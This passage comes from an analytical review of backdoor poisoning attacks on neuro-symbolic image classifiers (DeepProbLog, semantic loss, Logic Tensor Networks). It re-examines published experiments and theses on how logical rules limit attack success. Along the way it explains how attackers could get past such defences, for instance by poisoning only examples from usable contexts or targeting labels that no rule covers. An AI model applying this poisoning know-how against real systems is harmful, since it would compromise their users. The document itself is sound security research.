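which equals 1 for the sum 9, 0.6 for the sum 13 and 0.4 for the product 24. Anyone who builds a system that passes the context to the network, perhaps to improve accuracy, would lose much of the protection. An attacker might also get around the limit by planting a different trigger for each digit and then using the one that suits the context. Reachability assumes a single trigger.

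### When the bound holds

Corallo and colleagues state that the attack success rate cannot exceed reachability if the trigger makes the network read the same concept in every input. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the limit also holds when the network reads different triggered pictures as different digits, as long as the digit doesn't depend on the context. The success rate is then a weighted average of the rates for the individual digits, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

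The bound can fail if the network spreads its probability over several concepts. For example, a system might have three concepts, A, B and C, and three equally common contexts. A and B give the target in the first context, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third. The remaining concept gives some other answer each time. Any single concept works in two of the three contexts, so the reachability is 2/3. If the trigger makes the network give each concept a probability of 1/3, the target has probability 2/3 in every context, because two concepts lead to it, and the system always outputs it. The attack then succeeds on all inputs, well above the bound. Training on poisoned examples would also lead to these equal probabilities, because they minimize the loss on those examples.

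Corallo and colleagues later describe reachability as a sound upper bound for any attack, which is too strong a claim for rules like these. This does not affect their own figures, because in their arithmetic and clothing tasks two concepts never lead to the same answer in the same context, with one exception. Every digit times 0 is 0, but the target 0 has reachability 1 anyway.

The bound also depends on how often each context occurs. Corallo and colleagues take these frequencies from the test inputs they use to measure the attack. A defender who computes reachability before deployment would have to estimate them. A target that looks safe could also become exposed if a rare context became common.

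### The design of the experiments

Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with plain networks on four tasks. In the first two, the system adds or multiplies a handwritten digit and a context number. In the third, it classifies an item from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and the context is the class of a second item that goes with it. Under the rules, two items go together if they suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body, and some items suit every season. In the fourth, the network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts about a pictured traffic scene, such as whether there is an obstacle, and the program derives from them whether a car should go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

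Each plain network had the same image encoder as its DeepProbLog counterpart and was trained on the same data with the same optimiser. They differed only in what followed the encoder. In the plain network, an ordinary classification layer combined the encoder's features with the context and output the answer. In DeepProbLog, the encoder's output was turned into concepts, and the program computed the answer. The comparison is well matched, but it tests two differences together, because the plain classifier sees the context and DeepProbLog's network doesn't.

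The attacks used BadNets, WaNet, FTrojan and ReFool triggers with a poisoning ratio of 10%. Corallo and colleagues trained each combination with five random seeds and reported the average.

### Addition and multiplication

On the addition task, BadNets had an attack success rate of 0.998 to 0.999 against the plain network for the target sums 0, 9 and 13. Against DeepProbLog, its rates for those sums were 0.079, 0.098 and 0.101. WaNet and ReFool had success rates of 0.84 to 0.89 against the plain network and at most 0.10 against DeepProbLog. Clean accuracy stayed at about 97% or higher for all these models, so measuring it would not have exposed the attacks.

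The multiplication results depended heavily on the target. Each cell of the table below gives the success rate first on the plain network, then on DeepProbLog.

| Target | Reachability | BadNets | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.950 / 0.963 | 0.927 / 0.913 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.801 / 0.082 | 0.927 / 0.011 | 0.894 / 0.047 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.599 / 0 | 0.890 / 0 | 0.894 / 0 |
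| 24 | 0.102 | 0.807 / 0.100 | 0.803 / 0.067 | 0.896 / 0.088 |
| 81 | 0.100 | 0.801 / 0.073 | 0.916 / 0.010 | 0.934 / 0.036 |

The rules gave essentially no protection when the target was 0 but blocked the attack completely when it was 13. Since the program, network and triggers were the same in both cases, this is strong evidence against the general claim that rules make a system robust.

BadNets' average success rate against the plain network for the target 13 is 0.599 with a standard deviation of 0.489, as would happen if the attack succeeded almost always in three runs and failed completely in two. For the targets 1 and 81, the figures fit four successes and one failure. BadNets therefore sometimes failed even without any rules, and an average over five runs is only a rough measure of its success. In their discussion of multiplication, Corallo and colleagues report that all attacks on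 the plain network had a success rate of at least 0.84 for the target 13. This is true of BadNets, WaNet and ReFool in the addition task, but BadNets had a lower rate in multiplication.

FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks, against both the plain network and DeepProbLog. To rule out a mistake in their implementation, Corallo and colleagues also tried it on ordinary digit classification, where it averaged 0.604 with a standard deviation of 0.403. This shows that their implementation can work, but not reliably. They leave FTrojan out of their discussion of the arithmetic results.

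### What a failed attack scores

The formula for the attack success rate excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, so a trigger that does nothing should score close to 0. On the addition task, however, FTrojan scored 0.010, 0.102 and 0.059 against the plain network for the sums 0, 9 and 13, and almost exactly the same against DeepProbLog.

These numbers match the share of inputs whose correct answer is the target. Ten digits and ten contexts make 100 possible pairs. One pair adds up to 0, ten to 9 and six to 13, which gives shares of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.06. The multiplication scores match as well.

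| Target | Share of pairs with this answer | FTrojan on DeepProbLog | BadNets on DeepProbLog | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| Sum 9 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Sum 13 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Product 0 | 0.19 | 0.190 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Product 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Product 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product 24 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
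| Product 81 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.100 |

The most likely explanation is that the software counted the inputs that the formula excludes. If the trigger does not change the system's answer, the system still answers 9 for an input whose correct answer is 9, and the software records a success.

A breakdown of the success rates by context supports this. For multiplication with the target 0, Corallo and colleagues list 1,033 inputs with context 0. Anything times 0 is 0, so the correct answer for these inputs is already the target, and the formula would exclude them all. The counts for the ten contexts add up to 9,878, or about 98.8% of the 10,000 test images. This matches DeepProbLog's clean accuracy, so the counts appear to include every correctly answered input.

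The error matters most for the sum 9. Whatever digit the network reads, correctly or not, exactly one context in ten brings the sum to 9. The system therefore returns 9 for about a tenth of inputs whether there is no attack, a failed attack or a perfect one, so the 0.098 for BadNets does not show whether the attack worked. Applying the formula as written would solve the problem, because a failed attack would score 0, while a perfect one would succeed on 9 of the 90 remaining pairs and score 0.1.

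The average is still informative for other targets. When the target is the sum 0, a failed attack scores 0.01 and a perfect one 0.10. WaNet's 0.010 on DeepProbLog therefore means it failed, while BadNets' 0.079 means it mostly worked, although both scores look low. The main contrast between targets also holds, since the 0.999 for the product 0 is far above the 0.19 of a failed attack.

Corallo and colleagues also find that each target's reachability is close to its success rate averaged over the four triggers. For the sum 9, however, the average of 0.099 would be just as close to the reachability of 0.105 if none of the attacks had any effect. For the product 0, the average is only 0.766 because it includes FTrojan's failure. Comparing reachability with the highest success rate among the triggers would better test whether reachability is a ceiling, and BadNets comes close to reachability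 for every target in the table.

### Which digits the trigger produces

Corallo and colleagues do not name the trigger used in their breakdown by context, but the overall rates match those for BadNets. When the target was the product 24, the attack succeeded in only four contexts.

| Context | Digit that gives 24 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.331 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.367 |
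| 8 | 3 | 0.144 |

In each context only one digit gives 24, so the success rate is the share of triggered pictures that the network read as that digit. The four rates add up to 0.979, as one would expect if the network read almost every triggered picture as an 8, 6, 4 or 3, because each reading succeeds in only one of the four contexts. If the attack had failed, each rate would have been about 0.1, the share of pictures that show the digit, and the total would have been about 0.4. The attack therefore changed how the network read nearly all triggered pictures, although the overall success rate was only about 10%.

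The split fits the conflict between poisoned examples during training. The training loss favours an equal division between the four digits, and small differences between pictures can then determine which digit the network predicts. But Corallo and colleagues describe the rates as aggregated, so part of the split may come from combining several networks that each leaned towards a different digit.

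For the sum 9, the breakdown by context shows that the trigger took effect, which can't be determined from the average. If the trigger had no effect, the attack would have succeeded in about 10% of cases in every context. The actual rates ranged from 0.3% in context 0, where the network has to read a 9, to 30.3% in context 4, where it has to read a 5. The trigger made the network read pictures as a 5, an 8 or a 0 much more often than they actually show those digits.

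With the sum 0 as the target, the attack succeeded in 96.6% of cases when the context was 0 and never in any other context. An attacker who can wait until the context is 0 is therefore almost certain to succeed, even though the average success rate over all contexts is about 10%. How reassuring that low average is depends on whether an attacker who cannot change the context can still predict or choose it.

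The rules also appear to make the poisoning less efficient. A poisoned example can teach the network the sum 0 only if its context is 0, because the label is impossible in the other nine contexts. Corallo and colleagues set aside 20% of the 60,000 training images for validation and poisoned 4,800 of the remaining 48,000 or so. If they chose these at random, only about 480 had the usable context, an effective poisoning ratio of 1%. The products 1 and 81 also have just one usable context. On these three targets, WaNet scored between 0.010 and 0.011 on DeepProbLog, the same as a failed attack, and ReFool reached less than half of the ceiling. Both came much closer to the ceiling on the sum 13, which has six usable contexts.

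An attacker who knew the rules could avoid this waste by altering only examples from usable contexts, which the threat model would allow. Corallo and colleagues do not report trying this. It would not raise the ceiling, but some triggers that failed in their experiments might then succeed up to it. The low scores are therefore due partly to the rules and partly to a fairly careless attacker.

### Clothing and driving

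In the clothing task, the concept and the answer are the same. To make the system return "bag", the trigger has to make the network read every picture as a bag, whatever the context. So poisoned examples never pull the network towards different concepts, and the attacks came close to their ceilings.

Against the plain network, BadNets succeeded in at least 99% of cases for each of the four targets that Corallo and colleagues tried. Against DeepProbLog, it succeeded in 81.6% of cases for bags, 81.5% for trousers, 58.8% for T-shirts and 56.7% for ankle boots. The success rates of WaNet and ReFool were at most about 1.5 percentage points lower. Bags and trousers suit every season, and neither shares its part of the body with another class, so each is compatible with every context except itself.

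Within each context, the attack's success was almost all-or-nothing. With "T-shirt" as the target, it succeeded more than 99% of the time when the other item was a pair of trousers, a sandal, a sneaker or a bag, and never otherwise. With "bag" as the target, it succeeded more than 99% of the time in every context except another bag. Inputs whose answer is already the target also inflate these averages, but only by a few percentage points, because they are about a tenth of the total.

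The clothing results also show why context frequencies matter. A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten contexts, so an attacker who assumed all contexts were equally common would estimate its reachability at 0.4. The actual reachability was 0.605, because trousers and bags appeared as the context about three times as often as T-shirts did. BadNets exceeded the 0.4 estimate by almost 19 percentage points. The attacker would also have ranked ankle boots, estimated at 0.5, above T-shirts as a target, although T-shirts worked slightly better.

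FTrojan did work on clothing, but it was unstable. Its average success rates on DeepProbLog ranged from 0.254 to 0.560, and clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 77% and 83%. A victim who tested the system on clean pictures could have noticed the drop.

The driving task has no context and the network supplies all the concepts, so reachability is 1 if some combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 otherwise. With "forward" as the target, BadNets succeeded in 97.9% of cases on the plain network and 97.3% on DeepProbLog. With "stop" as the target, the rates were 97.9% and 98.4%. The attack succeeded this often even though it needed the network to get several concepts wrong in a coordinated way.

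With "forward and stop" as the target, BadNets succeeded in 99.7% of cases on the plain network, but neither it nor the other three triggers ever succeeded on DeepProbLog. The program derives "forward" only when nothing calls for stopping, and "stop" only when something does, so no combination of concepts leads to both. Corallo and colleagues also tried "no action" as a target. Like "forward and stop", this answer never occurs in the original dataset, but the rules permit it, and BadNets succeeded in 99.3% of cases. The contradiction between "forward" and "stop" therefore protected the system, while the target's absence from the clean data did not.

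Blocking the contradictory output "forward and stop" has limited practical value. An attacker who wants a car to keep driving when it should stop would choose "forward", which the rules have to allow. An attacker who only wants to confuse the downstream software might choose the contradiction.

WaNet was much weaker in this task, with success rates between 0.42 and 0.59 on both kinds of model, apart from the 0 for the impossible target. In their summary, Corallo and colleagues give an average of 0.684 over the four triggers for "forward" on DeepProbLog, but their results for the individual triggers average 0.846, and they do not explain the difference. Both figures are far above the 0 for "forward and stop".

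### The encoder still learns the trigger

Low success rates could mean that the rules prevent the network from learning the trigger, or that the network learns it and the program blocks the result. Corallo and colleagues investigated this by plotting the encoder's internal representations of clean and triggered pictures. In DeepProbLog, the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster whether or not the attack succeeded. The cluster was already visible with 1% of the data poisoned, a lower rate than in the plain network, and it tightened as they poisoned more. They conclude that the encoder learns the trigger and that any protection comes from the reasoning that follows.

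The breakdown by context supports the same conclusion for the product 24 and the sum 9, where the trigger clearly changed which digit the network predicted. The plots alone are weaker evidence because they cover only poisoning ratios from 1% to 10%, with no encoder trained only on clean data. A white square is unusual in a picture of a digit, so pictures with one might form a cluster even in a network trained without it.

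The conclusion also needn't hold for a target that is impossible in every context. If the training objective depends only on the probability of the labelled answer, an impossible label produces no gradient, so nothing trains the network to connect the mark with any particular digit. In that case, the rules may have prevented the backdoor for the product 13 from forming, as well as blocking its output. Measuring how often the trigger changes the network's reading of a digit, separately for each target, would show whether this happened.

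The distinction matters if the victim later changes the rules. If the network has learned to read marked pictures as the wrong digit, a new program that uses the same network may turn that digit into an answer the attacker can use. The program also gives little protection against untargeted attacks, in which the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and these succeeded on most of the tasks.

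## When the rules are only part of the training objective

Unlike DeepProbLog, systems that use the rules only in training can give answers that break them. Breaking a rule adds only a limited penalty to the training objective, which a strong enough signal from poisoned labels can outweigh. Three TU Delft students attacked such systems in their June 2025 bachelor's theses. Two attacked systems trained with semantic loss, and the third attacked Logic Tensor Networks.

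### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, designed their penalty for networks that output several yes-or-no labels at once. The network gives each label i a probability p_i, and a rule α allows some combinations of labels and forbids the rest. Imagine drawing every label at random with its own probability, independently of the others. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the result obeys the rule:

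SL(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} ( Π_{i: x_i = 1} p_i · Π_{i: x_i = 0} (1 − p_i) )

The sum runs over all combinations x that satisfy the rule. (The original definition leaves a constant factor open.)

Take the labels "moustache" and "male", with the rule that anyone with a moustache is male. Suppose the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "moustache" and 0.2 for "male". The rule allows three of the four combinations:

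- moustache and male: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- male without a moustache: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- neither: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

These add up to 0.28, so the semantic loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. Training can lower it by making "moustache" less probable or "male" more probable. Raising "male" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09, and lowering "moustache" to 0.1 instead would reduce it to 0.08.

The software adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

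Loss = BCE + λ · SL

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. It adds −log p for each label that should be present and −log(1 − p) for each that should be absent. The weight λ determines how much the rules count.

To measure the effect of the semantic loss penalty, Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid, with the rule that the output must be a valid path between two given points. Adding the penalty raised the share of test outputs that obeyed the rule from 7.0% to 69.9%. In a second task, ranking four kinds of sushi by a person's preferences, it raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. The rules were deliberately difficult, but even with the penalty, a large share of outputs broke them with no attacker involved.

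### How a poisoned label competes with a rule

Suppose that an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a woman and changes the label "moustache" from 0 to 1, leaving "male" at 0. Let m and g be the probabilities that the network gives to "moustache" and "male", and let s = m(1 − g) be the probability of the forbidden combination. For these two labels and this one rule, the objective is

−log m − log(1 − g) − λ log(1 − m(1 − g)) = −log s − λ log(1 − s)

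The term −log s comes from the labels and favours a high s. The other term comes from the rule and favours a low one. The minimum is at

s = 1 / (1 + λ)

which is 0.83 for a weight of 0.2, 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.33 for a weight of 2. No finite weight brings it to zero.

If the network keeps "male" near 0, the probability of "moustache" is about s. A system normally reports a label when its probability passes some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule would stop the attack completely once the weight passed about 0.67, but not at all below that. The attack success rate can therefore change abruptly with the weight.

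Because the objective depends only on s, the network can also reach the same minimum by giving "moustache" a probability near 1 and raising the probability of "male". With a weight of 2, these probabilities could be 1 and 0.67. The system would then report a man with a moustache, which satisfies the rule and contains the attacker's label.

### Rules about the target label

Becerra Merodio tested semantic loss on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The attack added a small square to the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images as having a moustache. About 4% of the faces in CelebA have a moustache, and more than 80% are labelled "no beard", so most of the poisoned examples contradicted the rules.

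The full set had 50 rules, and a second set of 48 left the moustache out of the rules linking one attribute to another. A third set contained only the four rules about the target. In two of them, a moustache, or any facial hair, implies "male", and in the other two, a moustache and "no beard" exclude each other. The second and third sets add up to 52 rules because two of the four also cover other facial hair and stayed in the set of 48 with the moustache removed. The results below are for a weight of 0.2 after 30 passes through the data (epochs).

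| Rules used in training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.82% |
| 48, without the target | 99.47% |
| 4, about the target | 99.89% |
| All 50 | 68.13% |

All four networks had about the same accuracy on clean images. The 48-rule and 50-rule sets differ only in their rules about moustaches, so the comparison supports Becerra Merodio's conclusion that rules don't protect a label that doesn't appear in them.

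However, the four target rules gave no protection at this weight, even though they mention the target. Becerra Merodio suggests that the penalty was too small because the software does not adjust it for the number of rules. The penalty depends on that number partly because semantic loss, by definition, can never fall when a rule is added.

Another possible reason is that, with only the four rules, the network can keep its output consistent by adding "male" and removing "no beard" whenever it sees the trigger. The full set also says that men don't wear lipstick, heavy makeup, earrings or necklaces, so adding "male" to a photograph of a woman who wears any of these would break those rules. The thesis reports only how often the network predicted a moustache, so its results don't show whether this happened.

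The 68.13% success rate also makes the defence look somewhat more effective than it is. Becerra Merodio repeated the attack on the full rule set with eight other triggers, and success rates reached as high as 78.23%. They were still fluctuating around 75% between epochs when training ended. The reduction is therefore closer to 20 to 30 percentage points than to the "more than 30%" given in the thesis. Fluctuation alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, since all nine runs stayed well below the plain network's 98.82%. But every run used the same random seed, and the size of the effect could differ with another.

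An attacker could also avoid the rules by choosing a different target. None of the 50 rules links eyeglasses, narrow eyes or an open mouth to any other attribute. If the result for the set of 48 holds more generally, an attack on one of these labels would succeed almost every time.

### The cost in accuracy

Increasing the weight made the rules much more effective, but the network became less accurate.

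| Rules | Weight | Balanced accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.1 | 77.56% | 99.86% |
| All 50 | 2 | 63.15% | 9.40% |
| 4, about the target | 0.1 | 78.21% | 99.27% |
| 4, about the target | 2 | 73.09% | 41.91% |

With the full set, a weight of 0.1 had no visible effect, while 0.2 gave the reduction described above. Given the two-label example, one would expect a sharp change like this.

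Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's accuracy on attributes that are present and on those that are absent, so guessing scores 50%. At a weight of 2, the full rule set removed about half of the network's advantage over guessing, a loss few people would accept from a defence.

Rules need not reduce accuracy so much. When Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on fully labelled data, semantic loss barely changed its accuracy (99.36%, compared with 99.34% without it), because correct labels always obey the rule that a picture shows exactly one digit. Becerra Merodio took the rules from correlations between attributes, and many are false for some faces. Under one rule, smiling people are attractive, and under another, people with big noses are not, so labelling a smiling person with a big nose either way breaks one of them. The penalty therefore also works against correct labels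 on clean images.

The four target rules have fewer exceptions, and increasing their weight reduced attack success more for each point of balanced accuracy lost. Raising it from 0.1 to 2 cut the attack success rate by 57 points and balanced accuracy by 5. The same increase for the full set cut them by 90 and 14 points.

Part of the apparent protection at high weights may come from general damage to the network. Becerra Merodio did not try the 48 rules without the target at a weight of 2, which would have shown how far attack success falls when the network simply gets worse. Because balanced accuracy combines all 40 attributes, a network that had stopped predicting moustaches would have an attack success rate of zero and almost the same balanced accuracy. Ruling this out would require checking how often the network still recognised real moustaches.

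### Extracting rules from data

The second thesis on semantic loss, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats* (Hamar, 2025), mainly examined the quality of the rules. It used 5,000 images from Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs in which every image of a species has the same attributes. The experiments covered 20 species and 45 attributes, with a weight of 0.1. The trigger was a WaNet warp, and the target was an imaginary animal with 13 attributes, some of which contradict each other. It has both hooves and flippers, lives in both the Arctic and the desert, and flies.

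Hamar compared a plain network with three sets of rules:

- **Correlation.** If two attributes have a correlation above 0.75, each implies the other, and if it is below −0.75, they exclude each other.
- **Implication.** A rule "if A, then B" qualifies if it holds for at least 95% of the species. This gave just over 500 rules.
- **Manual checking.** Starting from those implications, Hamar restricted the rules based on rare attributes, checked doubtful pairs by hand and removed conflicts. About 300 rules remained.

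The attack remained highly successful against the first two sets. Only the manually checked rules reduced its success significantly. Clean accuracy approached 90% in every case.

The second set is weak because logic counts "if A, then B" as true for every species that doesn't have A. With 20 species, the 95% threshold requires a rule to hold for 19, so an attribute found in just one species implies every other attribute. Hamar gives the example of two species that eat insects, one big and one small. Both "if it eats insects, it is big" and "if it eats insects, it is small" would hold for 19 of the 20 species and pass. Rules like these penalise correct labels, and the penalty can counteract poisoned labels only if those labels break more rules than correct ones do.

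Most of the manually checked rules are among the 500 implications, so any rules about the target's attributes that protected the network were probably in the larger set too, but they did not help there. Protection therefore seems to require rules that mention the target and are true of clean data.

How strong the protection was is hard to say, because Hamar presents the results mainly as graphs and measures success in an unusual way. It is not the share of triggered images that the network classifies as the imaginary animal, but a weighted accuracy over all 45 attributes. Suppose that the trigger has no effect, and that the network correctly gives an animal 15 attributes, of which 5 also belong to the target. Of the 30 attributes it marks as absent, 22 are also absent from the target. Under Hamar's formula, this failed attack would score

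(5/15) × (13/45) + (22/30) × (32/45) ≈ 0.62

The graphs run from 60% to 95%, so a score near the bottom could mean the attack had failed completely. Results for individual attributes would be more informative. They would show, for instance, whether it was harder to make the network predict that a land animal flies than that it eats meat.

Hamar suggests that a few handwritten rules with a high weight might protect a single important attribute. Becerra Merodio tested a similar setup, with the four target rules at a weight of 2, and the attack still succeeded about 42% of the time.

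### Truth values in Logic Tensor Networks

In a Logic Tensor Network, the rules can make up the entire training objective. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) proposed the method, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a fuller version. They write rules in a language called Real Logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. If a and b are the truth values of two statements, the basic operations are

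not a = 1 − a

a and b = ab

if a, then b = 1 − a + ab

In the moustache example, the rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Semantic loss uses the probability of obeying the rule, which is also 0.28 here, but the two methods give different numbers for more complicated rules.

For the addition of two handwritten digits, the rule is

∀(x, y, n) ∃ d₁, d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = n : digit(x, d₁) and digit(y, d₂)

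In words, for every training example with pictures x and y and sum n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ that add up to n, where x shows d₁ and y shows d₂. The network supplies the truth values of digit(x, d₁) and digit(y, d₂).

"There exist" and "for every" are averages of a special kind. For k truth values a₁ to a_k, the formulas are

there exist: ( (1/k) Σ aᵢ^p )^(1/p)

for every: 1 − ( (1/k) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

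With p = 1, both are ordinary averages. As p increases, the first approaches the highest truth value and the second the lowest. Suppose the sum is 1 and the two possible pairs of digits have truth values of 0.48 and 0.02. DeepProbLog would add them to get 0.5. Real Logic gives 0.25 with p = 1 and 0.43 with p = 6. Badreddine and colleagues gradually raise this p during training. The loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole rule.

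The formula for "for every" gives extra weight to examples that fit the rule badly, which could help an attacker. If 10% of the examples are poisoned and have a truth value of 0, and the rest have a value of 1, the ordinary average is 0.9. With p = 2, the value that Badreddine and colleagues use, the formula gives 1 − √0.1 ≈ 0.68. Fitting the poisoned examples can therefore improve the training objective more than their number would suggest.

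The rule also doesn't contradict the attacker's label. Guranda's attack puts a white square on one of the two pictures and changes the sum as if that picture showed a 1. A marked 4 and an unmarked 5 receive the label 6, and the network can satisfy the rule completely by classifying the marked picture as a 1. The rule therefore passes the false label on to the digit, much as a logic program does. The target digit appears in the rule, just as "moustache" does in the four target rules, but here the poisoned label is consistent with the rule.

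### Success on digits and success on sums

Guranda trained for 20 epochs on 3,000 pairs of digits, 10% of them poisoned. Accuracy is measured on the sums, while the attack succeeds only if the network reads every marked picture as a 1.

| Size of square in pixels | Position | Marked pictures | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Corner | First | 90% | 12% |
| 6 × 6 | Corner | First | 98% | 93% |
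| 4 × 4 | Centre | First | 90% | 89% |
| 6 × 6 | Centre | First | 95% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | Centre | First | 97% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | Corner | Both | 90% | 0% |
| 6 × 6 | Corner | Both | 94% | 0% |
| 6 × 6 | Centre | Both | 95% | 0% |
| 10 × 10 | Centre | Both | 95% | 0% |

The numbers are approximate, and elsewhere the thesis gives two different success rates for the 6 × 6 corner square, about 100% and 89%. The 12% in the first row probably means the attack failed, because about a tenth of the pictures show a 1 anyway.

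When both pictures carried the square, the poisoned sum was always 2. With the 6 × 6 square in the centre, the system returned this sum for 45% of the marked pairs, although only 3 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 2. An attacker who wanted that sum would therefore have succeeded almost half the time. The success rate on digits, however, was zero, and Guranda concludes that the attack failed completely because the network could not identify which digits made up the sum.

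One simple explanation for both numbers is that the network reads half of the marked pictures as a 0 and the other half as a 2. It would then never read a 1, but the digits would add up to 2 in half of all pairs of marked pictures. Training could easily get stuck there. When the digits 0 and 2 each have probability 0.5, the sum 2 has probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Moving a little probability to the digit 1, so that 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, lowers this to 0.415. Training would have to pass through these lower probabilities before the network could read both pictures as a 1.

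If this is what happened, the zeros depended on how training started. All four runs used the same seed. A different seed might have led the network to classify marked pictures as a 1, and the attack would then have succeeded on both the digits and the sum. The ambiguity Guranda describes is real, but it can't be relied on to prevent the attack.

### Collapsed models

Guranda also attacked a network that adds two-digit numbers, using four pictures per example and 30 epochs of training. The clean version was about 89% accurate. In all five experiments with a square in the corner, the attack success rate was 100%, but accuracy was 0.3% in four of them and 20% in the fifth.

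Guranda describes the models as fully hijacked, but an accuracy of 0.3% is about what we would expect from a network that read every picture as a 1, with or without the trigger. It would always answer 11 + 11 = 22, which is correct for 23 of the 10,000 possible pairs of two-digit numbers, or 0.23%. Such a network would have no backdoor, because the trigger would not change its behaviour.

Logic Tensor Networks can also fail to learn addition without an attack. Badreddine and colleagues found that training got stuck at the start in about one run in five, and they reported the average of the best 10 of 15 runs. Guranda ran each experiment once. The poisoned data probably contributed to the collapse, since all five models with a corner square failed and the clean one did not, but repeated runs would be needed to separate its effect from ordinary training failures.

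One model, with a 4 × 4 square in the centre of the two tens digits, did recover. Guranda trained it for 100 epochs because it was still improving. Accuracy rose to 85%, and the attack success rate fell from about 20% to 3%. Guranda attributes this to stronger symbolic constraints, since p had risen to 9. But this p is a parameter of the "there exists" quantifier, and increasing it makes the best combination of digits count for more without giving the rule more weight. The longer training may have been enough on its own. The collapsed models were not trained for as long, so it is unclear whether they would have recovered too.

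### Trigger size, position and warp

The size and position of the trigger mattered a lot in Guranda's one-digit experiments but hardly at all in Becerra Merodio's. Becerra Merodio compared squares of 1, 5 and 10 pixels across, placed in the corner, in the centre, or in all four corners and the centre together. The success rate ranged from 68% to 78% and was highest for single pixels in the four corners and the centre. Balanced accuracy stayed within one point.

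The amount of data may explain the difference. The network in the CelebA attack had about 16,000 poisoned photographs from which to learn even a single pixel, while Guranda's one-digit attack had 300 poisoned pairs. Guranda suggests that central squares work better because the network concentrates on the part of the picture containing the digit. These squares also cover some of the digit, which leaves less evidence for the correct answer.

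The small corner square was visible enough to learn. An ordinary digit classifier with the same architecture, trained on 6,000 images, gave the attacker's answer on 99.93% of test images with a 4 × 4 square in the corner. But that classifier received a label for each digit, while the Logic Tensor Network received only sums. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the logical rule or the lack of digit labels weakened the attack.

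Hamar found that stronger warps made the attack more successful on average across the plain network and the three rule sets. Most warped images had visible bends near the edges at the highest strength, but people could seldom tell them from the originals at the lowest. The attack on the manually checked rules also became more successful when Hamar raised the poisoning ratio from 5% to 10% and 20%.

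Hamar concludes that enough poisoned labels will overcome even strict rules, but the two-label example suggests a more limited conclusion. On each marked image, the balance between label and penalty depends on λ, the weight of the rules, and not on how many other images carry the trigger. A higher poisoning ratio probably helps the network recognise a faint warp, but λ still affects whether the network then gives the attacker's answer. Hamar kept λ at 0.1 throughout, so the experiments do not show whether a higher value would have withstood the additional poisoned data.

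## Wrong concepts that satisfy the rules

A targeted attacker needs a concept that leads to the chosen answer, but an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, so the rules exclude far fewer concepts. Corallo and colleagues give the example of a picture of a 5 with the context 8, where the correct sum is 13. If the trigger makes the network read the 5 as a 7, the program adds 7 and 8 and returns 15. The program can't detect the mistake, because its rules connect digits with sums and don't describe what a 5 looks like.

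### Adding one to every answer

In the untargeted attacks, Corallo and colleagues replace the answer y of each marked training picture with the next one:

y′ = (y + 1) mod |Y|

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers, so the last answer in the list becomes the first. The table gives the untargeted success rates, which count any wrong answer as a success, first for the plain network and then for DeepProbLog.

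| Task | BadNets | WaNet | ReFool | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.820 / 0.832 | 0 / 0 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.912 / 0.127 | 0 / 0 |
| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.976 / 0.763 | 0.302 / 0.199 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.832 / 0.815 | 0.851 / 0.849 |

On addition, the rules gave almost no protection, and the WaNet attack was much more successful against DeepProbLog than against the plain network. On multiplication, the same triggers on the same kind of pictures mostly failed against DeepProbLog. Clean accuracy on both tasks stayed at about 97% or higher.

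These rates aren't inflated the way the targeted ones were, because a trigger with no effect scores 0, as FTrojan did on arithmetic. A trigger might still cause errors by making the picture hard to read, even without a backdoor. This is unlikely for the warp and the reflection, since on multiplication they led to errors in only 0.6% and 12.7% of cases. Corallo and colleagues also plotted DeepProbLog's answers on the addition task and found that the attack had shifted them by one place, matching the poisoned labels.

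### Why addition and multiplication differ

In the addition task, a picture of digit z with context c has the answer z + c. The attacker changes it to

z + c + 1 = (z + 1) + c

so the poisoned label is exactly right for a picture of the next digit. A marked 3 should be read as a 4, whatever the context. All the poisoned examples of a given digit therefore train the network towards the same wrong reading, and none of them contradicts the rules.

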